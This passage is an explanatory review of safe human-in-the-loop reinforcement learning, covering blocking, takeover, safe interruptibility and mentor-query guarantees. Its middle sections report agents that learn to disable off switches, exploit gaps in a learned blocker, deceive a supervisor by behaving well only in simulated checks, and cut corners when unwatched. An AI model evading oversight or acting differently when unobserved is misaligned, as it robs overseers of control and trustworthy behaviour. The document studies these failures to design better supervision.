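# Preventing Harmful Actions During Human-in-the-Loop Training Without Losing Decision Quality

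## What the problem is and how success is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and shifts towards actions that have brought more reward. It needs to make mistakes to learn. Those mistakes are harmless in a video game, but a car or a robot arm at the same stage can injure someone before the agent has any record of what to avoid. In human-in-the-loop training, a person can stop, replace, correct or supply the agent's actions while it learns. The problem is to prevent harmful actions this way and still end up with an agent that decides well, while keeping the human labour affordable.

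Driving lessons follow the same arrangement. Since June 2018, British learners have been allowed to practise on motorways if an approved instructor sits beside them in a dual-control car, as the outgoing Chief Driving Examiner recalls in the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency's *Four decades in the passenger seat* (2025). Unlike an agent that starts with no knowledge, a pupil knows before the first lesson that collisions are bad, so the instructor doesn't need to let one happen to teach this.

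*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem for model-free agents, which learn which actions earn reward without building a model of how the world works. Such an agent learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and been penalized. Even a huge penalty for crashing cannot prevent the first crash, because the agent receives the penalty only when it crashes.

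Several methods partly avoid this problem. An agent can make its mistakes in a simulator, but what it learns must then transfer to the real world, and for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately. It can start by imitating a human, though Saunders and colleagues point out that any gap between the imitation and the human can produce an unsafe action, and that further trial and error can introduce new ones. An agent with a good model of the world might infer a danger it has never met, as chemists do with compounds nobody has handled, but the model must be accurate for situations the agent has not encountered. According to *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), an agent in a fully general environment cannot guarantee safety on its own and needs some outside guidance.

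### The agent's task in formal terms

The standard description of the task is a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The first two are a set of states (the situations the agent can be in) and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of discounted rewards.

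The value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) uses a small grid as an example. The goal cell gives a reward of +1, a lava pit gives −200, and every other cell gives 0. With a discount of 0.9 and the agent three moves from the goal, the first move of the shortest safe route is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. A first move that makes the route two moves longer is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A move into the lava is worth −200 if the run ends there.

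A new agent has none of these figures. If all its estimates start at zero, the move into the lava looks as good as any other. Suppose it picks one of the four directions at random one time in ten and otherwise does something safe. On each visit to the cell beside the lava, it has a 2.5 per cent chance of stepping in. After 100 visits, the chance that it has stepped in at least once is about 92 per cent.

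### Where a person can enter the loop

Ordinarily, the agent's action goes straight to the environment, which returns the next state and reward. Abel and colleagues place a piece of software, the protocol program, between the two. The person works only through this program, which can change any combination of the states the agent sees, the actions the environment receives, and the rewards the agent gets. The person doesn't need access to the agent's inner workings, so the same program can be used with agents of very different designs.

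The simplest way to use it for safety is blocking. In the grid, the agent stands beside the pit and proposes to move right. The program withholds the move, reports that the agent is still in the same cell, and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent isn't told that a person stepped in; it observes only a very bad reward and no change of position. Saunders and colleagues use a variant in which the overseer (the person who watches and may step in unasked) sends a safe action to the environment in place of the dangerous one, so the environment still advances. In both versions, the action executed differs from the one the agent proposed. A classifier trained on the overseer's decisions, called a learned blocker, can later take over the blocking.

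In a takeover the person controls the agent for a stretch of time, like an instructor who grabs the wheel and keeps it until the car is back in lane. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, write the executed action as

â = I · aₕ + (1 − I) · aₙ

where aₙ is the agent's action, aₕ is the human's, and I is 1 when the human intervenes and 0 otherwise. Blocking fits the same formula. What a takeover adds is a run of consecutive human actions, from which the agent can learn how to get out of trouble as well as what to avoid.

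Methods differ in how they decide when control changes hands. Among those that *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews, HG-DAgger leaves the decision to the supervisor, while ThriftyDAgger bases it on estimates of novelty and risk. In other designs, the agent decides when to query a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted policy. These designs do not quite fit the idea of a protocol program because, as Abel and colleagues concede, an agent with no knowledge of the protocol cannot ask informative questions. A system built on queries therefore needs an agent that can estimate what it does not know. Queries also change what the human must be able to do. An overseer who blocks actions must recognise every catastrophic one as it comes, whereas the mentor in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* need only know one safe thing to do.

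People can also teach without touching the controls. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, list evaluative feedback, advice on actions, preferences between actions and demonstrations among the human roles during learning. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, compares how much effort some of these require from the person. Demonstration requires the most, since the person must perform the task many times, and it offers no correction when the agent later meets a situation that no demonstration covered. Evaluation requires the least, because a person can judge a manoeuvre of a many-jointed arm without being able to perform it. Since the judgement comes after the manoeuvre, penalties and preferences can make the next attempt safer but can't prevent harm during the current one unless somebody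 is also ready to block the action or take over.

### Harmful actions and poor ones

Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one the overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car may drive slowly while it learns, but it may not hit a pedestrian. In the grid, the agent loses 0.15 for taking the detour and about 200 for entering the lava. Abel and colleagues also define catastrophic actions by this kind of gap, as worse than others by orders of magnitude. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, defines them by whether the agent can recover, since a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely later. Similarly, a candidate in the British driving test can make 15 ordinary faults and pass but fails for a single serious or dangerous one, according to the government page *Driving test faults and your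 result*.

The border is less clear than these definitions suggest. According to the same page, an ordinary fault can become a serious one if the driver keeps making it. A definition based on the overseer's judgement also leaves out any harm the overseer fails to recognise.

Overseers also intervene for both kinds of fault. They may take the controls because a robot arm is about to strike someone, or because it has been circling the same cup for a minute. A count of interventions that combines the two reasons is a poor measure of how much harm the overseer prevented. *UniIntervene* (2026) observes that methods that confine an agent to safe states cannot detect behaviour that is safe but makes no progress.

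Timing matters as much as severity. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a change of course just before it is enough to prevent it. In the video game Pong, an agent that must keep its paddle out of a forbidden zone can move away at the last moment, but the decisive error behind a lost point may lie hundreds of frames back. Abel and colleagues compare this to driving. If an overseer reacts in one second and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, a car travelling at 5 metres per second stops within about 7 metres, while one travelling at 30, a motorway speed, needs about 94. At the higher speed, an overseer who waits until an obstacle is 50 metres away has no safe action left to substitute. The overseer needed to block an earlier action, such as speeding up in fog, that looked harmless when the agent proposed it.

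Harms of this second sort are much harder for the overseer to prevent. Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes in their Atari experiments, so their overseers needed no skill at the games. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) raise a related objection to methods that correct only the current action, because the states that follow may be more dangerous. They also apply each correction to a number of predicted future steps. If that number is too large, the correction may be wrong for the later steps.

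### Three measures

British driving instructors must manage risk while giving pupils as much responsibility as possible for their learning. Both demands appear in *The test of continued ability to instruct (standards check)*, the guidance for examiners who assess instructors, and a score of 7 or less on risk management is an automatic fail. Training an agent involves the same two demands, and the supervision must also be affordable.

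Harm during training is the number of harmful actions the agent executes, weighted by severity where possible. Harmful actions that it proposes should be counted separately, because they show how dangerous the agent would be if the blocking stopped. One harmful action per ten thousand steps is a low rate, but it adds up to a thousand harmful actions over ten million steps. If an agent does no harm in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 harmful runs in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence.

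Decision quality is how well the agent does its task. It is measured at three points: while the agent learns, after training with the overseer still present, and after the overseer has left. During training, the executed actions mix the agent's choices with the overseer's, so a good score may reflect the overseer's skill rather than the agent's. The score can continue to overstate the agent's ability if the agent remains dependent on the overseer. Li and colleagues warn that an agent can learn to exploit its overseer, for instance by always driving off the road near the edge, which forces the overseer to take over. They therefore penalize the agent for actions that trigger an intervention.

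Theorists often measure decision quality by regret, the gap between what the agent achieved and what a reference policy, often the mentor's, would have achieved. A human is an imperfect reference. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people corrected simulated robots on three tasks, and the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. The participants stepped in when a robot was failing or making too little progress, so these figures do not show how well people spot dangerous actions.

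Human work is the time that people spend watching, deciding, acting and answering. The number of interventions is the easiest part to record, and driving examiners have a box for "examiner took action", according to the guidance *Car driving test*. But this number is a poor measure of total work, because an overseer who steps in twice in eight hours has still watched for eight hours. The work can also lead to harm, because frequent requests can exhaust the expert, as Li and colleagues note, and a tired expert gives late or wrong answers.

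An invented example shows why all of these measures have to be reported together. A warehouse cart makes 1,000 fifteen-minute training trips, and an action is harmful if it makes the cart hit a worker.

| Method | Workers hit in training | Trips completed in training | Completed afterwards, overseer present | Completed afterwards, overseer gone | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody watches | 30 | 60% | 92% | 90% | 0 |
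| A rule blocks every movement | 0 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0 |
| An overseer takes over at the first sign of trouble | 0 | 95% | 95% | 50% | 250 |
| An overseer blocks only when a collision is close | 1 | 70% | 90% | 88% | 250 |

If we compared only injuries and hours, blocking every action would look best, even though the cart would never move. Driving examiners record a milder form of this, "undue hesitation", as a fault. Early takeover gives excellent results only while the overseer is present, because the cart has seldom had to get itself out of difficulty. The late blocker produces the best cart of the three supervised methods but allows an injury.

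Stepping in early can reduce how well a robot performs after training. On a drawer-opening task in *TimelyDAgger* (2026), success after training was 42 per cent when the expert took over immediately and 78 per cent when the expert took over at step 80, with the same amount of expert action in both cases. Waiting 80 steps is acceptable when the robot is opening a drawer, but the overseer may not be able to wait that long when the robot's next movement could hurt someone.

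### Why the problem is open

No published method has combined zero harm, good decisions and a practical amount of human work in a complex setting. Saunders and colleagues came close in two simple Atari games but fell short in a third, where the dangers were more varied. Their labour estimates are more discouraging. If an agent rarely attempts the forbidden action, the overseer must review about 100,000 safe observations for each catastrophic one, and teaching a classifier even the simple Pong rule would take 110 days of human time.

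Robotics still has this problem. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) describes a "human bottleneck" in which people keep the training safe, but their fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long it can run. *UniIntervene++* automates the supervision with a second learning system that times interventions, chooses corrective actions and returns control, but it keeps human takeover as a backstop, so a person still has to be present.

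Training without a person in the loop has so far meant accepting some harm. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses an automatic recovery controller, which cut falls during training by factors of 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8 on three simulated bodies, with the controller's own training included. The reduction was large on the first body but modest on the other two, and on a real robot the remaining falls could still injure someone nearby. Greater caution went with lower performance in the experiments of *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), where a single setting controls how pessimistic the agent is about the unknown. The paper attributes this to an inherent trade-off between pessimism and exploration.

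## Theory: how stopping an agent's actions changes what it learns

An agent learns from what happens after it acts, so an overseer who stops an action also changes what the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, which earns the robot nothing. The person only wants to protect the robot from the rain, but the interruptions also give it more reason to stay indoors and sort.

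The robot's learning rule determines whether its policy shifts that way. Two agents can learn opposite policies from the same interventions because the formulas that update their estimates differ in one term.

### The modified-action process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add a sixth part to the Markov decision process. It is a function that gives the probability of each executed action a, given the agent's policy π and the state s:

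P_A(a | π, s)

With no overseer, an action is executed with the probability the policy gives it. If an overseer replaces every forbidden action with a fixed safe one, the forbidden actions are never executed, and their probability is added to that of the safe action. The result is a modified-action Markov decision process. Langlois and Everitt call the agent's own rule for proposing actions the virtual policy, and the resulting policy over executed actions the empirical policy.

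The function depends on the whole policy, so it can describe an overseer who first tests the agent in a simulator or inspects its neural network before letting it proceed. It also covers unintended changes, such as a damaged motor. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) extends the framework to drones that observe only part of their situation.

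The agent chooses an action before it knows whether the overseer will step in. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws Langlois and Everitt's diagram to make this clear, because the original could suggest that the agent sees the intervention first. But the agent may learn the pattern of interventions over many episodes, as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes.

An agent that has learned the pattern of interventions can avoid them by steering towards states where the overseer has less control, for instance by hiding or by disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also change what it proposes in the current state so that the overseer allows the action, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. Saunders and colleagues encountered the policy incentive when one of their agents found gaps in a learned blocker.

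### Four learning objectives

Every learning rule works toward a policy that meets some condition, and Langlois and Everitt compare four such conditions. All four lead to an optimal policy in an ordinary Markov decision process, but they can lead to different policies when an overseer changes the agent's actions.

Direct reward maximisation is the simplest approach. Evolution strategies, for example, test whole policies and favour those that receive the most reward, without evaluating individual steps. This produces the best policy for an environment that includes the overseer, so the agent adapts to interventions in every way that increases its reward, and both adversarial incentives are present.

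The other three conditions estimate the value of single actions, and they differ only in which next action a′ they assume:

- Bellman optimality (Q-learning): Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × expected Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action with the highest estimate in the next state s′
- Virtual policy value: the same formula, where a′ comes from the agent's own policy π
- Empirical policy value: the same formula, where a′ comes from P_A, so it is the action that the environment receives

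The Bellman formula does not include the overseer. Q-learning assumes that the agent will be free to take the best next action, whether or not the overseer would allow it, so its solution is the best policy for a world without an overseer. The virtual version has the same solution, and neither version gives the agent an incentive to evade supervision.

Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, learns from the next action actually taken, so in its usual form it aims at the empirical policy value, and its estimates include the effect of later interventions. When a Sarsa agent picks its current action, however, it compares the options as if its choice would be carried out. It may therefore avoid states where the overseer intervenes, but it has no incentive to disguise its proposals once it is in such a state.

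Suppose an agent in state S can take a long route worth 6 or go to state E. Going to E earns nothing, and the discount is 0.9. At E, the agent's preferred action is worth 10, but the overseer replaces it with an action worth 2 on half the visits.

Q-learning assigns E a value of 10 and the route through it a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent goes to E. Under supervision, the agent's return on this route averages 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 2) = 5.4. It would earn more on the long route, but it keeps going to E however long training lasts. Sarsa assigns the route through E a value of 5.4, so the agent takes the long route.

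To include direct reward maximisation in the comparison, we add a third action at E that is worth 8 and that the overseer always allows. Q-learning still proposes the action worth 10. Sarsa would also propose that action at E, so it still values E at 6 and avoids it. Direct reward maximisation finds the action worth 8 and earns 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The last column of the table assumes that learning stops when the overseer leaves.

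| Learning rule | What the agent does | Average with the overseer | Average after the overseer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Goes to E, proposes the action worth 10 | 5.4 | 9 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Takes the long route | 6 | 6 |
| Direct reward maximisation | Goes to E, proposes the action worth 8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Which of these we should want depends on why the overseer steps in. If the reason is temporary and has nothing to do with the task, like the rain, Q-learning gives the right result. Orseau and Armstrong address this case, and they assume the designer has written a correct reward function. But suppose the action worth 10 injures someone and the reward function doesn't account for the injury. An agent that ignores interventions learns nothing from them, so once the overseer has gone it will cause the injury on every visit.

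### What the agents did in experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested all four objectives on a small task called Simulation-Oversight. The agent chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality, and in either place it can complete the job or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the job earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3. One time in ten, the agent lands in the place it did not choose.

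For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended in the same policy. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept catching them. By the rules of the task, that policy averages −2.6. Empirical Sarsa also tried to exploit the flaw everywhere but chose the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and that policy averages 0.6. The evolution strategy needed far more training, and it learned to complete the job in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. That policy averages 2.7, compared with 1.8 for an agent that chooses reality and always does the job properly.

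The agent that had learned to deceive its supervisor therefore got the highest score. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable here, because their constant failures show the supervisor that the reward function has a flaw.

They also adapted two grid tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first detours to a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. In these tasks, both taking account of changes to actions and ignoring them gave one good result and one bad one. The evidence for virtual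 Sarsa is a little weaker because some of its off-switch runs fluctuated between strategies, probably due to a fixed learning rate.

Leike and colleagues had found the same split in neural-network agents. Rainbow, a form of deep Q-learning, ignored the off switch, while A2C, which adjusts its policy directly from its own experience, learned to disable it. However, they had removed one of Rainbow's usual features, which adds up the rewards received over several steps before estimating the rest. When they used three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the calculation now included rewards from the executed actions. A routine change to speed up learning can therefore make Q-learning sensitive to interventions again.

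The four results also don't cover policy-gradient algorithms, an important family of methods that raise the probability of actions that turned out well. Langlois and Everitt tested the basic one, REINFORCE, on a three-action task in which the environment tended to execute the action to which the policy gave the lowest probability. REINFORCE behaved unlike any of the other agents, and they left the explanation to future work. It averaged −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and 0.55 for the evolution strategy.

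### When the overseer blocks an action every time

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning reaches the policy described above if the agent visits every pair of state and action infinitely often and its learning steps shrink at a suitable rate. Virtual Sarsa must also gradually stop exploring. A visit counts for the action that is executed, which may not be the one the agent chose. An agent without an overseer can usually meet the visit condition by acting at random now and then, but this may not be enough when an overseer can replace the random actions too.

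In the original example, without the action worth 8, suppose the overseer replaces the preferred action on every visit to E. The agent never receives the 10. If the software records each outcome under the executed action, the estimate for the preferred action keeps its initial value. If that value is 0, E looks worth 2 and the agent takes the long route, as Sarsa does. If it is 20, the route through E looks worth 18, so the agent takes it on every trip and receives 2 each time without correcting the estimate. Q-learning does not find the true value of 9 in either case, so the result that it ignores interventions does not cover an overseer who always blocks the action.

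Empirical Sarsa's condition may also have no solution. Langlois and Everitt construct an overseer who steps in only when the agent is certain to choose a particular action. As long as the agent sometimes chooses something else, that action looks best. Once the agent always chooses it, the overseer substitutes a different action, which makes the agent's choice look worse than an alternative, so no policy is stable.

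Orseau and Armstrong deal with the visiting condition by making the interruptions unreliable. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, its own policy eventually performs as well as it could if nobody ever interrupted it again. The policy that earns the most under interruption can fail this test. In their two-state proof, an agent that is never interrupted earns 2 by entering a state where an operator could interrupt it. When interruptions succeed at least half the time, entering that state earns the agent at most 1.75, so it does better to stay out forever and earn 1.8.

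In their scheme, an interruption succeeds with probability θ, which starts below 1 and rises towards it. This is the chance that the button works once somebody has pressed it. One suitable schedule, for the nth visit to a state, is

chance of a random action: ε = c/√n
chance that the interruption works: θ = 1 − c′/√n

where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With m possible actions, each action gets through with a probability of at least (1/m) × ε × (1 − θ) = cc′/(mn). The sum of 1/n over all visits grows without limit, so the agent executes every action infinitely often, and Q-learning is safely interruptible. Ordinary Sarsa is not, although a simple modification makes it so.

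This schedule is no use for preventing catastrophes. Suppose an agent has four actions, one of which is dangerous and tried only at random, and both constants equal 1. Over 10,000 visits to a single state, the dangerous action reaches the environment about 2.4 times on average, and on the first visit the button does not work. Setting c′ to 0.01 cuts the average to about 0.02, but the expected total still grows without limit as visits increase. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover irreversible harm. Orseau and Armstrong present safety during learning as a related but different problem.

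### Recording the proposed or the executed action

The agent only needs to rank a harmful action below the safe ones, so it doesn't need to learn the action's exact value. Whether it learns this ranking depends on what the training software records when the overseer steps in.

Suppose the overseer blocks the preferred action at E every time and substitutes the safe action, which is worth 2. The software can record the outcome under the action the agent proposed or the one the environment received, and it can add a penalty, here −200. The table gives the resulting estimates, assuming the safe action otherwise earns its usual 2. When the penalty is recorded under the executed action, the estimate also assumes that the safe action occurs only as a substitute.

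| Outcome recorded under | Penalty | Estimate for the blocked action | Estimate for the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action | None | Stays at its starting value | 2 |
| Executed action | −200 | Stays at its starting value | −198 |
| Proposed action | None | 2 | 2 |
| Proposed action | −200 | −198 | 2 |

The Q-learning theorem assumes that each step is recorded under the executed action, without a penalty. Leike and colleagues had to alter their Rainbow software to do this, and they stress that the off-switch result depends on it. This method gives the agent no information about the danger of the blocked action, so the agent may try that action once the overseer has gone, either because its starting estimate is high or during random exploration. Adding a penalty makes this worse, because the penalty is recorded under the safe action and the agent learns to avoid that action instead.

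If the software records the outcome under the proposed action without a penalty, proposing harm looks as good as proposing the safe action, because the overseer always replaces the harmful action with the safe one. The agent therefore has no reason to stop proposing harm. Recording this way also changes how Q-learning responds to supervision. In the original example, where the overseer steps in on half the visits, the preferred action now averages 6, the route through E is worth 5.4, and Q-learning takes the long route. Langlois and Everitt make the same point about the whisky. If the software records the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats the drunkenness as part of the environment and learns not to drink. They add that this works only if the change depends on the policy's choice in the current state. It would not work for the supervisor who tests the whole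 policy in simulation.

Recording a proposed action with a penalty teaches the agent to avoid it. Abel and colleagues use this method in their lava grid, and the agent can keep avoiding the action after the overseer is gone. But the penalty also makes the overseer part of the task. This brings back the incentives that Q-learning lacked, because the agent can now earn more by proposing harmful actions the overseer fails to recognise, or by going where the overseer cannot see. A mistaken block can also make the agent's decisions worse, because the agent learns to avoid an action that may have been its best. Some methods avoid relying on a penalty alone by also training the agent on the overseer's own actions during a takeover.

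### Removing bad actions and keeping the best one

Mistaken blocks do no lasting damage if the best action always remains available. Abel and colleagues show how a teacher with imperfect knowledge can guarantee this. Suppose the teacher estimates the value of every action in every state with an error of at most β. In each state, the teacher blocks only the actions whose estimates are more than 2β below the highest estimate.

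The best action always survives. Its estimate is at most β too low, and any other action's estimate is at most β too high, so no other action can appear more than 2β better. A worse action can also survive, but only if its true value is within 4β of the best action's. The margin accounts for 2β of that gap, and estimation errors account for the other 2β.

This rule easily removes catastrophic actions. In the lava grid, where the best move is worth 0.81 and entering the lava is worth −200, a teacher whose estimates could be wrong by up to 50 would still block the lava every time and keep both the short route and the detour. But the condition must hold for every action in every state. If the teacher overlooks one lava pit, their estimate there is wrong by about 200 and the guarantee no longer holds.

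The 4β limit also applies more narrowly than Abel and colleagues state. They apply it to all the agent's future reward, but their proof covers only single actions. An agent that gives up 4β at every step can lose as much as 4β/(1 − γ) in total, or 40β with a discount factor γ of 0.9.

One experiment tested blocking in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, with an added speed limit for the paddle. A program did the blocking in place of a person. Some of the agent's moves therefore had no effect and brought large penalties, but this did not appear to harm its learning. After 400,000 actions, an agent that was never blocked performed almost as well, but its total score over the whole period was around five times worse. In a small environment like the lava grid, the program can store each action the person blocks, and the person can stop supervising once the list is complete. That may mean staying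 until the agent has attempted every catastrophic action once.

An action on such a list stays blocked on every later visit to the same state. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) instead studies supervisors whose decision depends on how the agent reached the current state. One example is a wheeled robot with a faulty motor that is more likely to fail after two right turns in a row. A similar rule on a four-by-four grid forbids two consecutive moves to the right. An agent that starts in the top left corner and moves right may not move right again, but if it reaches the same cell by going down, right and up, the supervisor allows the move.

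Chen proves that a supervisor of this kind preserves optimality if and only if the permitted sequences "cover" the environment, meaning that for every state except the goal, and for every action, at least one permitted sequence leads to that state and then takes that action. The ban on two consecutive moves to the right satisfies this condition. A rule that allows the agent to move right only immediately after moving down violates it, because no downward move ends in the top row, so the agent can never try moving right from there.

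A designer can check this condition in advance only if the environment is known and each action has one certain result, but can build the supervisor without that knowledge. The supervisor must also be able to disable any action. If it disables all of them at once, the agent is stuck and the episode ends early.

A move into lava is harmful however the agent arrived, so a supervisor that always blocks it can never satisfy Chen's condition. Chen requires the agent to be able to learn the value of every action, but the agent can find the best route without knowing exactly how bad the lava is, as long as the supervisor blocks only actions that are never best. Chen's approach suits harms that depend on the order of actions, such as the motor failure. But the agent still learns the best policy for the unrestricted task, which may include the forbidden sequence, so the supervisor has to stay in place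 after training if the motor is still faulty.

### After the overseer leaves

Leike and colleagues built a grid task called the absent supervisor to test whether agents behave differently when nobody is watching. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. A short path crosses a yellow tile, where the agent loses 30 points if the supervisor is present and none otherwise. The supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see which. The designers want it to take the long path every time.

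Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the short path whenever the supervisor was absent. Leike and colleagues trained each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the result is weak evidence of how reliably this happens. But the learning rules give us reason to expect it, because the agent treats episodes with and without the supervisor as different states, and crossing the tile is penalized only when the supervisor is present. Q-learning is unaffected by an overseer who replaces actions, but it doesn't prevent this behavior, because this supervisor changes the reward and all the learning rules depend on reward.

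An agent's behaviour after the overseer leaves therefore depends on how the overseer intervened. If the overseer replaced actions and the software recorded only the executed ones, the agent never learned that its proposals were wrong. If the agent received penalties, it learned to avoid the penalised actions, but perhaps only when it can tell that somebody is watching. When the overseer is present throughout training, the data contain no examples of the overseer being absent, so the agent's later behaviour depends on how it generalises.

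Leike and colleagues suggest several remedies but do not test them. A designer could penalise the agent for any correlation between its actions and the supervisor's presence. A reward function learned from people might extend the supervisor's judgement to unsupervised episodes, if it generalises well enough. The supervisor could also inspect at random, so that the agent always has reason to act as if it were being watched. If the short path saved six steps and the agent could not detect an inspection, inspecting more than one episode in five would make the shortcut worse on average than the long path, since the expected penalty at one in five is 0.2 × 30 = 6. The agent would still cross the tile while learning this, including in episodes that nobody inspected.

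## Theory: guarantees for agents that ask a person before acting

An agent that asks a mentor before every action saves the mentor no work. Theorists therefore look for an agent that is nearly as safe as its mentor, does the task at least as well, and asks less and less often as it learns.

### One irreversible choice

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why an agent needs outside information. The agent chooses once between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

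Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell. It may be in either of two worlds, which differ only in which of two actions leads to Heaven and which to Hell. If it picks the first action with probability p, its expected loss over T steps is p × T in one world and (1 − p) × T in the other. For any p, at least one of these losses is T/2 or more. A better learning rule can't help, because the agent learns which world it is in only by making the choice.

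Most guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming either that the agent can recover from any mistake or that somebody resets it to the start at regular intervals. Others compare the agent with a good policy only from the state the agent has already reached. By that standard, an agent stuck in a trap where every action is equally bad is performing optimally. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms with guarantees of this kind keep exploring, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

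Plaut studies an agent that has no mentor but may abstain on any round. Plaut finds that abstaining helps only if some inputs resemble what the agent already knows, because otherwise the agent has no safe way to explore. An agent that acts on the first round regardless of the input can suffer infinite expected regret, because losses in this model can be arbitrarily large.

### Measuring the chance of catastrophe

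Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, start with an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. At each step it sees an input, then either acts or queries the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of a step is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through the whole run:

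chance of avoiding catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

A product of payoffs suits this goal better than a sum. If every payoff is 0.9999, the average is nearly perfect, but the product over 10,000 steps, which is the chance of getting through them all, is only 37 per cent.

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Total regret must shrink towards zero as the planned length of the run, T, grows. In ordinary learning theory, only the average regret per step must shrink towards zero, so a learner can make 1,000 mistakes in a million steps and still meet the standard. The designer knows T in advance and makes the agent more careful when T is larger. The number of queries must also grow more slowly than T, so that the agent asks on a shrinking share of steps.

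The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The mentor need not be perfect, but low regret means only that the agent is about as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can supply a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

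To act without asking, the agent has to apply old answers to new inputs. The assumption that allows this is local generalization. If x is the current input and x′ is an earlier one, then

|payoff at x of the mentor's action for x − payoff at x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

where L is a constant. In words, the mentor's answer for a similar situation is almost as safe as the right answer for this one. The 2025 paper gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm across and the other 3.1 mm, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the assumption fails for a description that records only size. A better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or have the full description, but it does need to measure how far the current input is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about.

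Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that it cannot do so even where ordinary learning is possible.

### Why too few queries lead to catastrophe

Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1, its maximum. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

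In their proof, inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. They divide this range into equal sections. In each section, one action is safe throughout, and the other becomes slightly risky towards the middle. Both actions are safe at the borders, so the action that is safe throughout can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

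With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 queries and L equal to 1, at least 9,000 sections contain no query. The agent has to guess on about 900,000 steps and guesses wrong on about half of them. Each wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and the average is 1 in 40,000. After 450,000 wrong actions, the chance that the agent has avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

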